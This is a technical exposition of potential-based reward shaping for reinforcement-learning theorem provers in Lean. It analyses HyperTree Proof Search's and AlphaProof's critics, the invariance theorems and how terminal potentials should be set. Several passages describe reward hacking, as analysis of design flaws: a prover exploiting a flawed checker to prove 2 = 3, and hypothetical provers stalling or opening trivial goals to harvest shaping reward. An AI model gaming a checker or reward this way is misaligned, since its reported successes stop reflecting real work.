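# Learned critics as shaping potentials in reinforcement-learning theorem provers

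## Proof search as a decision problem, and what a shaping potential does

Reinforcement-learning theorem provers learn to write machine-checked proofs by trial and error. They work inside a proof assistant such as Lean, whose kernel, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects each finished proof. Some, including Meta's HyperTree Proof Search and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, also train a critic, a network that scores unfinished proofs by their chance of success or by the reward still to come. A designer could also use the change in that score as a reward after every step, on top of the reward for a finished proof. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping, and a score whose changes are used this way is called a potential, written Φ.

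A prover might then collect more reward by reaching states its critic scores highly than by proving theorems. If the potential never changes, a 1999 theorem rules this out, because the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property is called policy invariance. A critic changes throughout training, but invariance can still hold under conditions on which version of the critic scores each end of a step, how attempts end, and how the learner treats stored experience. Papers do not always state these conditions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) presents the guarantee as holding for a changing potential too, and lists zero potential at terminal states as the only requirement. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets considerably more requirements.

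HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof use their critics to guide search, but neither uses the critic's score as reward. Treating these critics as potentials is an outside interpretation rather than a description of how the systems work.

### Tactic proving as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated choice in reinforcement learning. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each change, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. *TacticZero* (2021) modeled interactive proving this way for the proof assistant HOL4, and *Lean-STaR* (2024) did so for Lean. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives a particularly clean version. A state is a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove at one point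 of an attempt, with their hypotheses. An action is a tactic, a command that turns a goal into zero or more new goals. The proof assistant runs the tactic and returns the next proof state, and the same tactic in the same proof state always gives the same result. An attempt ends in a success state when no goals remain, or in a failure state as soon as the prover issues an invalid tactic. The reward is 1 for the step that completes the proof and 0 for every other step.

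A proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" starts in a proof state with one goal, the statement itself. The tactic `intro h` moves "p and q" into the hypotheses under the name h and leaves the goal "q and p". `obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h` splits h into a proof of p and a proof of q. Then `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` combines them in reverse order, and no goals remain. After `intro h`, the prover could instead have used `constructor`, which would have replaced "q and p" with two goals, q and p.

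Ousherovitch and Tewari simplify by letting the kernel govern every transition. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) separates two stages. Lean first elaborates each tactic by matching it against the library, generating the new goals and recording any errors. The kernel then checks the elaborated proof as a whole. On this account, the reward of 1 comes from the kernel, and elaborating a tactic without error does not yet produce any reward. Kim and Yun also define the state differently, as the text of the proof so far, so a state can never recur within an attempt.

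With γ = 1, a long proof is worth as much as a short one. Setting γ = 0.99 favors shorter proofs, since a proof of ten tactics is then worth about 0.91 at the start and a proof of fifty about 0.61. A penalty for each tactic has a similar effect, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's reward in terms of such a penalty.

This reward is sparse, because it is zero at nearly every step and nearly every early attempt ends without any reward. Suppose a proof takes thirty tactics and the prover picks the right one 80% of the time. It then completes that proof in roughly one attempt out of 800, and its chance of completing it within 64 attempts is below 8%. Other proofs of the same theorem improve the odds, but long proofs are hard to find by chance because the probability of completing a proof shrinks with each tactic it needs. When an attempt fails, the final reward of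 0 does not identify the tactic that went wrong.

Lean's error messages help only partly. Kim and Yun describe their trained model's attempt at a 2019 Olympiad problem about an unknown function f on the integers. The model wrote out the given equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic that cannot reason about an unknown function. Lean accepted every earlier tactic and reported its first error at `omega`, although the whole approach was hopeless. The main attraction of a good critic is that it would have given the attempt a low score long before Lean reported an error.

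### Three uses of a critic

The most common use of a learned critic in theorem proving is to guide search. The search program keeps a collection of unexpanded proof states and uses the critic's scores to help choose which to work on next. A bad critic wastes search effort and may leave the prover with poor examples to learn from, but it doesn't change the reward, which is still 1 for a finished proof and 0 for an unfinished one.

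A critic can also serve as a baseline when the prover's policy, its rule for choosing tactics, is in training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, does not ask simply whether an attempt succeeded. It asks whether things went better than the critic expected. As Kim and Yun set it out, the method computes at each step the error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

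where r is the reward and V the critic's estimate, and then combines these errors over the steps that follow into an "advantage" that makes each choice more or less likely in future. The purpose is to reduce the noise in the training signal. Some methods do without the critic: Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several proofs of the same theorem, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In both cases the reward itself stays as it was, although δ plainly resembles a shaped reward, and this turns out to matter for advantage estimation.

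Adding the change in score to the reward is different because it changes the quantity that the prover maximises. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction, classing signals that affect only the choice of actions or the gradient estimate as "reward-adjacent" guidance and noting that the invariance theorems apply directly only to terms added to the task reward.

Kim and Yun offer a partial precedent for reading a prover's signals as a potential. They give every tactic in an accepted proof a reward of 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, a model trained this way solved 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 57.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. On the ProofNet benchmark, the two tied at 19%. Kim and Yun interpret the scheme as a rough version of potential-based shaping, with Φ as the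 probability of completing the current proof prefix, but they explicitly disclaim any formal optimality guarantee. That caution seems right, because their reward for an opening tactic depends on whether the proof succeeds many steps later, and the difference between the potentials of two neighbouring states cannot depend on that.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

A well-known failure of careless shaping is that the agent learns to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each step costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step towards the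 goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore nets 2 and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 on every round trip and can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

A prover could do the same. Many rewriting tactics have an inverse, so suppose that one tactic lifts the critic's score from 0.2 to 0.5 and another brings it back to 0.2. If the designer pays for rises and ignores falls, the pair is worth 0.3 each time around. Charging for the falls closes the loophole, and this is the idea behind the result that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. They considered shaping rewards of the form

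F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ may be any function of the state, and showed that adding F to the task reward preserves the optimal policy.

The reason is a cancellation. Let an attempt pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The learner discounts the reward of step t by γᵗ, so the shaping rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) enters once with a plus sign, on arrival at s₁, and once with a minus sign, on departure from it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. The sum collapses, like a telescope, to

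γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀) and a term that depends on where the attempt ends. The starting state is the theorem to prove, so −Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the prover does. If attempts never end, the other term goes to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If they do end, the usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 at every ending. This rule needs care in a prover, where attempts can end in several ways.

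The short proof above shows the cancellation in numbers. Let γ = 1, and suppose the critic scores the proof's three unfinished states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with Φ = 0 at the end.

| Tactic | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| `obtain ⟨hp, hq⟩ := h` | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |

The shaping rewards sum to −0.2, which is −Φ(s₀), so the total reward for the attempt is 0.8. The shaping reward at the final, successful step is −0.9, which cancels the 0.7 the prover has already received for progress and subtracts the initial potential of 0.2. If the prover instead applies `intro h` and then an invalid tactic, the shaping rewards are 0.3 and −0.5, which again sum to −0.2, and there is no task reward. The total for success still exceeds the total for failure by exactly 1, as it did before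 shaping, but the prover now gets feedback after its first tactic.

The full argument uses the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation sets Q*(s, a) equal to the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q* available in the next state s′. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtracts it again inside the "best Q*" term. The right-hand side now contains the shaped reward R + F, and Q* − Φ appears wherever Q* stood before. So Q* − Φ solves the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and because that equation has only one solution, Q* − Φ is the shaped problem's optimal Q-value. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language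 Models* (2026) notes that the converse follows from swapping the two problems and using −F.

Klassen adds that the same shift holds for every policy. Shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because no real prover reaches the optimum. The case γ = 1 needs two further assumptions, that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing end state and that Φ is 0 there. A cap on the number of tactics guarantees the first, provided that the state records how many remain.

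The shift also suggests what a good potential looks like. If Φ equals the optimal value V*(s), the best Q* in state s, then the optimal value of the shaped problem is 0 everywhere, and Klassen concludes that a designer should try to approximate V*. In theorem proving with γ = 1 and no limit on length, V* is 1 for every state that has a proof and 0 for every state that has none. A prover with that potential would receive 0 for each tactic that keeps the state provable and −1 for a tactic that makes it unprovable. Actual critics are much less precise, and one trained on a prover's own successes and failures estimates that prover's chances, not those of an ideal prover. By the theorem, the optimal policies stay the same even if Φ is quite wrong.

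### What is sufficient and what is necessary

Under the theorem, the potential form is sufficient in every decision process that meets the conditions above, whatever its transitions and task reward. It is necessary only for a guarantee that covers all such processes. If F does not have the potential form, then for some transitions and task reward, maximising the shaped reward yields a policy that is suboptimal for the task. Ng and colleagues qualify the necessity claim with the words "unless further assumptions are made" about the underlying process, and they exempt positive linear rescaling of the reward, such as a reward of 2 for a proof instead of 1.

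A prover's designer knows the transitions and the reward, so a shaping term outside the potential form may be harmless in that one setting. Suppose that γ = 1 and that any invalid tactic incurs a penalty of 0.1 and ends the attempt. No potential Φ that is 0 after both success and failure can produce this penalty, because in a state one tactic away from success, Φ would have to be 0 to leave the successful step unchanged and 0.1 to penalize the invalid one. Yet the best possible return from any provable state is still 1, and only a policy that is certain to find a proof attains it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe additive change even given certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions, while Bahrpeyma reviews broader safe classes that depend on restricting the shaping signal itself. A critic's score can be wrong in ways nobody has listed, so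 it is a poor candidate for an exception, and the potential form is the natural place to start.

Neither half of the theorem guarantees faster learning. Invariance means that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a prover with a misleading potential may take far longer to find them.

### A fixed potential as a table of initial values

Wiewiora (2011, first published in 2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how a fixed potential affects a learner during learning. In Q-learning, the learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the largest entry for the next state. Wiewiora compares a learner that starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F with one that starts from Q₀ +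 Φ and receives no shaping reward. Given the same sequence of experiences, the two make identical changes to their tables at every step.

We can see why from the numbers in the short proof. Let Q₀ be 0 everywhere. On the first tactic, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.3 and its table entries are all 0, so its error is 0.3. The unshaped learner receives no reward, but its table starts with 0.5 for the next state and 0.2 for the current one, so its error is also 0.3. On the last tactic, the shaped learner's error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The unshaped learner receives 1 where its table predicted 0.9, so its error is also 0.1. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors stay equal as both tables are updated. In effect, a fixed potential is an initial estimate of the values, which the learner then corrects with experience.

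The two tables always differ by Φ(s), so the learners behave alike only if adding the same constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change how they choose actions. Wiewiora calls policies with this property advantage-based. They include always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random choices, and the usual softmax rule, which picks actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between their values. A prover that gave up on any goal whose value fell below a fixed threshold would not have this property.

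When a learner must reach a goal state, initial values that are too low can make the time to first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic values keep that time polynomial if transitions are deterministic, as they are in Lean. Because a shaping potential is equivalent to a choice of initial values, using a critic that gives low scores to provable but unfamiliar goals would amount to setting those values too low.

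It is doubtful how much of this carries over to a modern prover. Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their values in a table, and extends to related methods such as Sarsa, but a prover built on a neural network has no table. Adjusting the network's value for one proof state also shifts its values for many others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for nonlinear networks. Bahrpeyma also cites 2025 experiments in which Müller and Kudenko measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning by adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in the idealised theory.

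Both results also assume that Φ is fixed. The designer writes an initial table once, before learning starts, so a potential that keeps changing has no single table to match. The telescoping sum requires each state to have the same score when the prover arrives as when it leaves. Suppose that the critic updates in the middle of the short proof, and that the second state scores 0.5 when the prover arrives but 0.6 when it leaves. The shaping rewards become 0.3, 0.3 and −0.9, which sum to −0.3 instead of −0.2. The difference of 0.1 is the amount by which the update raised the state's score, and an attempt that went through other states would have a different error. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to pair the scores so that they cancel even while the potential changes.

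## HyperTree Proof Search: a critic that estimates whether a goal can be proved

The theorem on fixed potentials holds for any function of the state, so a designer could use a network that already scores unfinished proofs as the potential. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes such a critic, trained at Meta. For each goal, it estimates the chance that the prover will find a proof. Lample and colleagues used this estimate only to guide search. Using it as a potential requires two decisions that their work did not: how to combine the estimates for several open goals into one number, and what number to give an attempt that has ended.

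### Searching a hypergraph of goals

HyperTree Proof Search works backwards from the theorem. Each node of its search graph is a goal, and each tactic links a goal to the set of subgoals it leaves, which may be empty. The graph is called a hypergraph because a link runs from one node to a set of nodes. The paper's opening example is the theorem that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` leaves two subgoals, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1. The first is already a hypothesis, so `exact` closes it. The second needs a rewriting tactic and then another `exact`. The finished proof is a tree inside the hypergraph, with the theorem at the root and an empty set at the end of every branch.

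Treating goals separately lets the search reuse a goal that appears on several branches and work on different goals in parallel. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a later tool for proof search in Lean, adds that separating goals simplifies the critic's task, since a full proof state can grow arbitrarily complex and the critic would have to judge all its goals together. Some goals can't be separated because they share a metavariable, a hole that a later tactic fills, and filling it for one goal fills it for the other. Lample and colleagues detect these dependencies and keep such goals together.

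The search repeats three steps until it finds a proof or runs out of budget, which during training is between 1,000 and 10,000 expansions.

Selection starts at the root. The program picks a tactic there, then picks one for every subgoal of that tactic, and so on down to goals that it has not yet expanded. In Lean, it picks the tactic t for goal g with the highest value of

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(total visits to g) / (1 + visits to t).

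Here Q is the average value of t in earlier rounds, P is the probability the policy network gives t, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Early choices mostly follow the policy network. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and choices come to depend mostly on Q.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to play chess and Go, follows a single path down the tree. A prover could do the same by treating the choice of subgoal as the move of an opponent who tries to pick the hardest one. Lample and colleagues decided against this because it can neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove. Most tactics leave only one or two goals, so following all of them takes little extra computation.

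In the expansion step, the policy network proposes between 8 and 48 tactics for each leaf goal of the selected tree. The proof assistant runs them, and those it accepts become new links. A goal is solved once some tactic leaves no subgoals or only solved ones. It is invalid if the proof assistant rejects every proposed tactic, or if every accepted tactic leads to an invalid goal.

Back-propagation then gives each leaf of the selected tree a value: 1 if the goal is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's score otherwise. The value of any goal higher up is the product of its subgoals' values. In one example, the tree has three leaves, one solved and two with critic scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so the root gets 1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The tactic at the root had one earlier visit, worth 0.5, so its average drops to 0.27, slightly below another tactic's average of 0.3.

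Multiplying the subgoals' scores is correct if the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume "for simplicity". The assumption can fail when both subgoals need the same lemma, because a prover that doesn't know the lemma will fail at both. If the prover has a 0.7 chance at each of two subgoals, its chance of proving both is 0.49 if they are independent, but could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on how they are related. It is 0.7, the minimum of the two scores, when the prover always proves both or neither. *Aristotle* (2025), a more recent Lean prover, directs its search by the weakest subgoal instead of a product. It picks the most promising tactic and then works first on the subgoal with the lowest lower bound.

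### What the critic's score means

The critic and the policy are the same transformer with the same weights. To score a goal, the program gives it to the network with a marker for the scoring task, and restricts the output to PROVABLE or UNPROVABLE. The score is the probability of PROVABLE.

The critic's training targets come from finished searches. A solved goal gets a target of 1 and an invalid goal gets 0. For an unsolved goal that the search visited often enough, the target is the average value of the tactic the search preferred there. This "soft" target distinguishes the critic from an earlier design by Polu and Sutskever, which assigned 0 to every goal without a proof.

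The word PROVABLE is slightly too strong, because a goal can be true, and even have a short proof, and still end up invalid when none of the sampled tactics work. *Aristotle* also tries to prove the negation of a goal, which can show that the goal is false. HyperTree Proof Search has no such check, so its critic learns how well one policy does with one search budget. Proof length also affects the critic's targets. Each search uses a randomly drawn depth penalty of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and any penalty below 1 reduces the values as they are passed up the tree. A goal that needs a deep proof may therefore get a lower target than its chance of success would justify.

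The critic also inherits any flaw in the proof checker. Lample and colleagues wrote Equations, a simple environment for proving identities and inequalities. An early version checked constant expressions by approximate arithmetic, and the prover learned to exploit the approximation to prove any statement. For example, it proved 2 = 3 by applying exponentials to both sides until both rounded to zero. A critic trained on those searches would score every goal near 1, and under that checker it would be right. Potential-based shaping would not fix this, because the task reward itself was wrong.

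### The critic ablation

Lample and colleagues tested the critic by removing it and, separately, by replacing its soft targets with hard ones, which were 0 for every goal without a proof. They ran both tests in Equations and in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. The Metamath figures are the percentage of theorems proved within eight searches, and the Equations figures are the percentage of 160 identities proved at least once during training.

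| | Soft critic | No critic | Hard critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 68.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Metamath, test | 57.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Equations, identities | 78.1 | 65.6 | 63.1 |

The soft critic clearly helped in both environments, but the comparison between soft and hard targets is less clear. They tie on the Metamath test set and differ by one point, or about ten theorems, on the validation set. In Equations the gap is 15 points, and the hard critic does worse than no critic, which Lample and colleagues attribute to overly pessimistic targets. That explanation makes sense, since one leaf with a score near 0 brings the product for the whole tree close to 0. But the difference between the hard critic and no critic is only four identities, 101 against 105, and Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each variant only once because repeating the runs would have been too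 expensive.

The "no critic" variant gives every leaf of the selected tree a value of 0.5, so a tree with one leaf scores 0.5 and a tree with three scores 0.125. The search still favours tactics that leave fewer goals. The ablation therefore measures the benefit of telling goals apart over merely counting them. The measured benefit may also include some improvement to the policy network, because the two networks share their weights and the variant also drops the critic's training task.

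The critic only guided the search, so none of this is evidence about shaping. The policy network learned to imitate the tactics in the shortest or fastest proofs found. That training uses no reward, so a shaping reward could not be added to it. Using the critic as a potential would require training the policy with a reward-based method, such as PPO.

HyperTree Proof Search's 2022 results are now out of date as measures of proving ability. The system proved 41% of the MiniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. *VERITAS* (2026), which searches for proofs with general-purpose language models, solved 212 of the 244 problems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 202 with GPT-6 Luna. It also has a critic, which uses the statement and the rejected attempts to estimate whether further search will succeed. The search budget is cut for theorems with an estimate below 0.1. Without the critic, the search phase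 cost 41% more and solved one more theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5, and cost 26% more and solved five more with GPT-6 Luna. The critic in *VERITAS* therefore saved money but led to slightly fewer proofs, whereas the one in HyperTree Proof Search led to more.

### Combining goal scores into one potential

Suppose a designer does train a prover by reward and wants to derive a potential from this critic, with its weights frozen. (In the real system, the provers fetch new weights throughout training.) The potential has to be a function of the proof state, so it should use the critic's own scores rather than the averages the search computes. Those averages depend on how long the search has run and which random settings it drew, so the same proof state would have different values on different occasions.

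A proof state may contain several goals. The designer can multiply their scores, as the search does, add them, or take the logarithm of their product. If the critic is fixed, each method gives a function of the proof state and therefore a valid potential, but the resulting rewards for the same tactic can be very different.

If a tactic splits a goal with a score of 0.5 into two goals with scores of 0.7 each, the product of the scores falls from 0.5 to 0.49, so at γ = 1 the shaping reward is F = −0.01. The sum rises from 0.5 to 1.4, so F = +0.9. The table shows the attempt through to the end, assuming that one tactic closes each goal and that the potential is 0 once the proof is complete.

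| Tactic | F, product | F, sum | F, logarithm (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the goal in two | −0.01 | +0.90 | −0.02 |
| Close one goal | +0.21 | −0.70 | +0.36 |
| Close the other | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.36 |
| Whole attempt | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.69 |

Each total is minus the potential of the starting state, as the telescoping sum requires, so none of the three potentials changes which policy is best. But using the sum as the potential rewards the prover for opening goals and penalizes it for closing them. In Lean, the tactic `have` introduces an intermediate claim, which becomes an extra goal. A prover could therefore gain nearly 1 each time it claimed something trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Later penalties would cancel these gains, but a prover early in training has not yet learned to anticipate them, so it would learn to keep opening goals.

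A related problem arises when a search underestimates what new goals will require. *LEVER* (2026), a prover that searches for proofs with particular qualities, can look for "pure" proofs, which cite few results from outside the theorem's own subject. The natural estimate for an open goal is 0 outside citations, since a proof may need none. With that estimate, drawing a new decomposition always looked better than keeping the current one, and the search graphs became huge. *LEVER* fixed this by assigning each open goal a constant estimate of 4 citations.

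Rewarding tactics for reducing the number of goals is not safe either. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried a reward for each tactic equal to the fraction by which it reduced the number of goals, or 0 if the number did not fall. This is not potential-based, because a tactic that adds goals is not penalized. Closing a goal directly earns a total of 1, while splitting it in two and closing both halves earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In the experiments, training with this reward worked slightly worse than training with success and failure alone, but it is not known whether the extra reward for splitting goals was the reason.

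The choice between the product and its logarithm is less clear-cut. Kim and Yun allow the potential to be any increasing function of a proof prefix's value, including the logarithm. At γ = 1, the two potentials always reward and penalize the same tactics, but by different amounts.

When the potential is the product of the goals' scores, the reward for closing one goal depends on all the others. Closing a goal with a score of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.27 if the only other goal has a score of 0.9, but 0.03 if the other has a score of 0.1. The smaller reward is reasonable if the second goal will probably make the proof fail anyway. But the reward also becomes very small when a state has many goals. Ten goals at 0.7 have a product of about 0.028, and closing one of them gives a reward of about 0.012. Using the logarithm of the product gives a reward of 0.36 in all these cases, because the logarithm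 is a sum with one term for each goal.

The logarithm is also 0 at a solved state without any special rule, since a product over no goals is 1. But a goal with a score of 0 has a potential of minus infinity, and the invariance argument needs potentials to be finite. In principle the critic never outputs exactly 0, but the search assigns 0 to invalid goals, so a designer would have to set a floor on the score. A floor of 0.001 corresponds to a potential of about −6.9. Even with this floor, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the potential as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5, although the first is probably just noise in the network. With a discount factor below 1, a prover also receives a positive shaping reward for staying in a state with negative potential, because discounting shrinks a negative number towards 0. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of −6.9, this reward is about +0.07 per tactic.

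The product looks like the better starting point for most purposes because it stays between 0 and 1, which bounds its errors. The logarithm might suit proofs with many separate goals if the critic is accurate at low scores.

### When an attempt ends

The telescoping sum leaves a term for the state where the attempt ends, and so far we have assumed that this term is 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that a nonzero term can change which policy is optimal.

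Grześ's counterexample has two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Under shaping, entering the first is worth 1000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the one with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but then the potential of the state before it causes the same problem. In a prover with γ = 1, the potential of the last unfinished proof state would remain in the total reward. A proof completed from a state with a score of 0.9 would then earn 0.5 more than an equally good proof completed from a state with a score of 0.4.

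A prover's attempt can end in success, failure or a timeout. The HyperTree Proof Search conventions suggest a potential of 1 for a solved state, 0 for an invalid state, and the critic's score for the state reached at a timeout. These values are wrong as potentials, although they make sense in a search.

Suppose that γ = 1 and the prover is in a state with a score of 0.7. It can take a route that completes the proof with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to an invalid state, or it can stall, for example by rewriting a + b as b + a and back again until time runs out. (HyperTree Proof Search deletes tactics that lead in a circle, but a reward-trained prover that works through one attempt at a time may have no such rule.) Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both options, the route earns an average of 0.3 in task reward and 0.3 from the potential of the solved state, for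 a total of 0.6. Stalling earns more, because it ends with a potential of 0.7 even though it earns no task reward.

With a potential of 0 at every ending, the route earns 0.3 and stalling earns 0.

The size of the problem depends on how accurate the critic is. If the chance of success from a state is p, trying earns 2p on average and stalling earns the state's score, so stalling earns more only when the score is more than twice the true chance. With an accurate critic, that would never happen. But no learned critic is accurate everywhere, and a prover trained on this reward is in effect searching for states that the critic overrates.

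Lean is deterministic, so the 0.3 must come from the prover's own random choice of tactics. A prover that always found the proof would earn 2, which is still more than it would earn by stalling. When a proof is within reach, this mistake therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change the ranking of the imperfect policies, which are the ones that matter during training. When no proof is within reach, it changes the optimal policies too, because every policy earned 0 before shaping, and the best policy afterwards is to find a highly scored state and wait there.

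The other ways of combining scores make the problem worse if the endings keep their potentials. With the sum, a prover could open twenty goals with scores of 0.7 and let time run out with a potential of 14. The logarithm is automatically 0 after a success, but a failure keeps its negative potential. With a floor of 0.001, the route earns about 0.3 − 0.7 × 6.9, or −4.5, while stalling earns about −0.36. Even with an accurate critic, which would have given the state a score of 0.3, stalling would earn about −1.2, still far more than the route.

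Grześ shows that when γ = 1, the endings can have any potential, not only 0, as long as they all share it, because it then adds the same amount to every attempt. This no longer works when γ is below 1, because discounting makes a positive potential add more to an attempt that ends sooner, which rewards giving up early.

Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential will not necessarily be 0 at the end of an attempt, so the designer has to set it to 0 there. This critic will not produce that 0 on its own, because training pushes the score of every solved goal towards 1. On the last step, the shaping code has to replace the critic's score for the final state with 0, which gives F = −Φ(current state), whatever the reason for stopping.

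### Why the clock belongs in the state

Setting the potential to 0 when time runs out creates a problem, because the prover may pass through the same proof state in the middle of another attempt. Grześ allows the state to keep its usual potential there and to have potential 0 only in the attempt that stops at it. But then Φ might be 0.7 for a proof state with tactics left and 0 for the same proof state with none, so Φ is not a function of the proof state. The theorem requires Φ to be a function of the state. Defining the state as the proof state together with the number of tactics remaining meets this requirement.

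A prover that isn't given this number receives seemingly random penalties, because the same tactic in the same proof state can earn different rewards. In the stalling example, a useless rewrite in the state with a score of 0.7 usually earns a shaping reward of 0, but it earns −0.7 when it is the last tactic.

The task has the same problem even without shaping. A proof state that is six tactics from completion is worth 1 to a perfect prover with ten tactics left and 0 to one with five. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this state aliasing. Situations that differ only in the time remaining look identical to the learner, so it learns an inaccurate average of their values. In one of their experiments, a learner moved around a small grid for at most three steps, with a penalty of 1 for each move and rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners.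 When it couldn't observe the time remaining, it always set off for the nearest reward, even if it could not get there in time. A learner that could observe the time remaining stayed where it was in those cases and avoided the penalty for moving.

The network can take the remaining time as a single extra input. Pardo and colleagues added this input, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it markedly improved PPO on a range of simulated control tasks. It would also let a prover change its approach as time ran short. A prover with thirty tactics left may do best to break the problem into careful steps, while one with two left may do best to try a powerful automated tactic that usually fails.

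Even with a clock, the potential must still be zero at the end. In another of their examples, the learner gains 1 point for jumping into a trap, then loses 1 point per step. A learner with a clock waits until the last moment and jumps. If the critic's score still counted at a time-out, a prover with a clock could similarly use its last tactic to reach the highest-scoring state available, even if that state was useless for the proof.

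Once the state includes the number of tactics remaining, the potential could be the critic's score multiplied by the fraction of tactics remaining. With a budget of ten tactics, each useless rewrite that leaves the critic's score at 0.7 would then incur an immediate penalty of 0.07. The potential is still a fixed function of the enlarged state, so the optimal policies stay the same, but the prover is penalized for stalling much sooner than if the potential dropped from 0.7 to 0 on the last tactic.

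All this assumes that the time limit is part of the task. Often it isn't, because a designer may want a proof of any length and cut attempts off only to save computing time. For such cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a time-out as an interruption, in which the learner adds its own estimate of the value of the state where the attempt stopped, as if the attempt had continued. The designer should then leave the potential at the cut-off unchanged. Suppose γ is very close to 1, and the interrupted state has a true value of 0.6 and a potential of 0.7. Under shaping, the learner's value estimate is about 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the 0.7 from the last shaping reward brings the total back to the correct 0.6. If the designer sets the potential to 0 and the learner still adds its estimate, the total is −0.1, and every attempt that runs out of time looks far worse than it was.

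Handling interruptions requires γ below 1. At γ = 1, a prover that stalls forever in a state with a score of 0.7 keeps that 0.7 as shaping reward, because it never reaches an ending where the 0.7 would be subtracted.

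## AlphaProof: a value network that estimates how much of the proof remains

AlphaProof's critic estimates how many more tactics a proof needs, rather than the chance that the prover will find a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the system, which proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Larger systems now use AlphaProof as a component. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes one agent in which a general-purpose language model drafts proofs with gaps and can call AlphaProof on individual subgoals.

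Like the policy in HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof's policy learns to imitate the tactics in proofs that the search has found, so the shaping rewards below are hypothetical. They assume that a designer freezes a copy of the critic and uses it to shape the reward for training a prover.

### What the value measures

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. An encoder processes the text of the Lean proof state, a decoder proposes tactics, and a value head on top of the encoder estimates the return. According to the supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues, the value head has 64 bins. It assigns a probability to each, and the resulting distribution gives the expected return.

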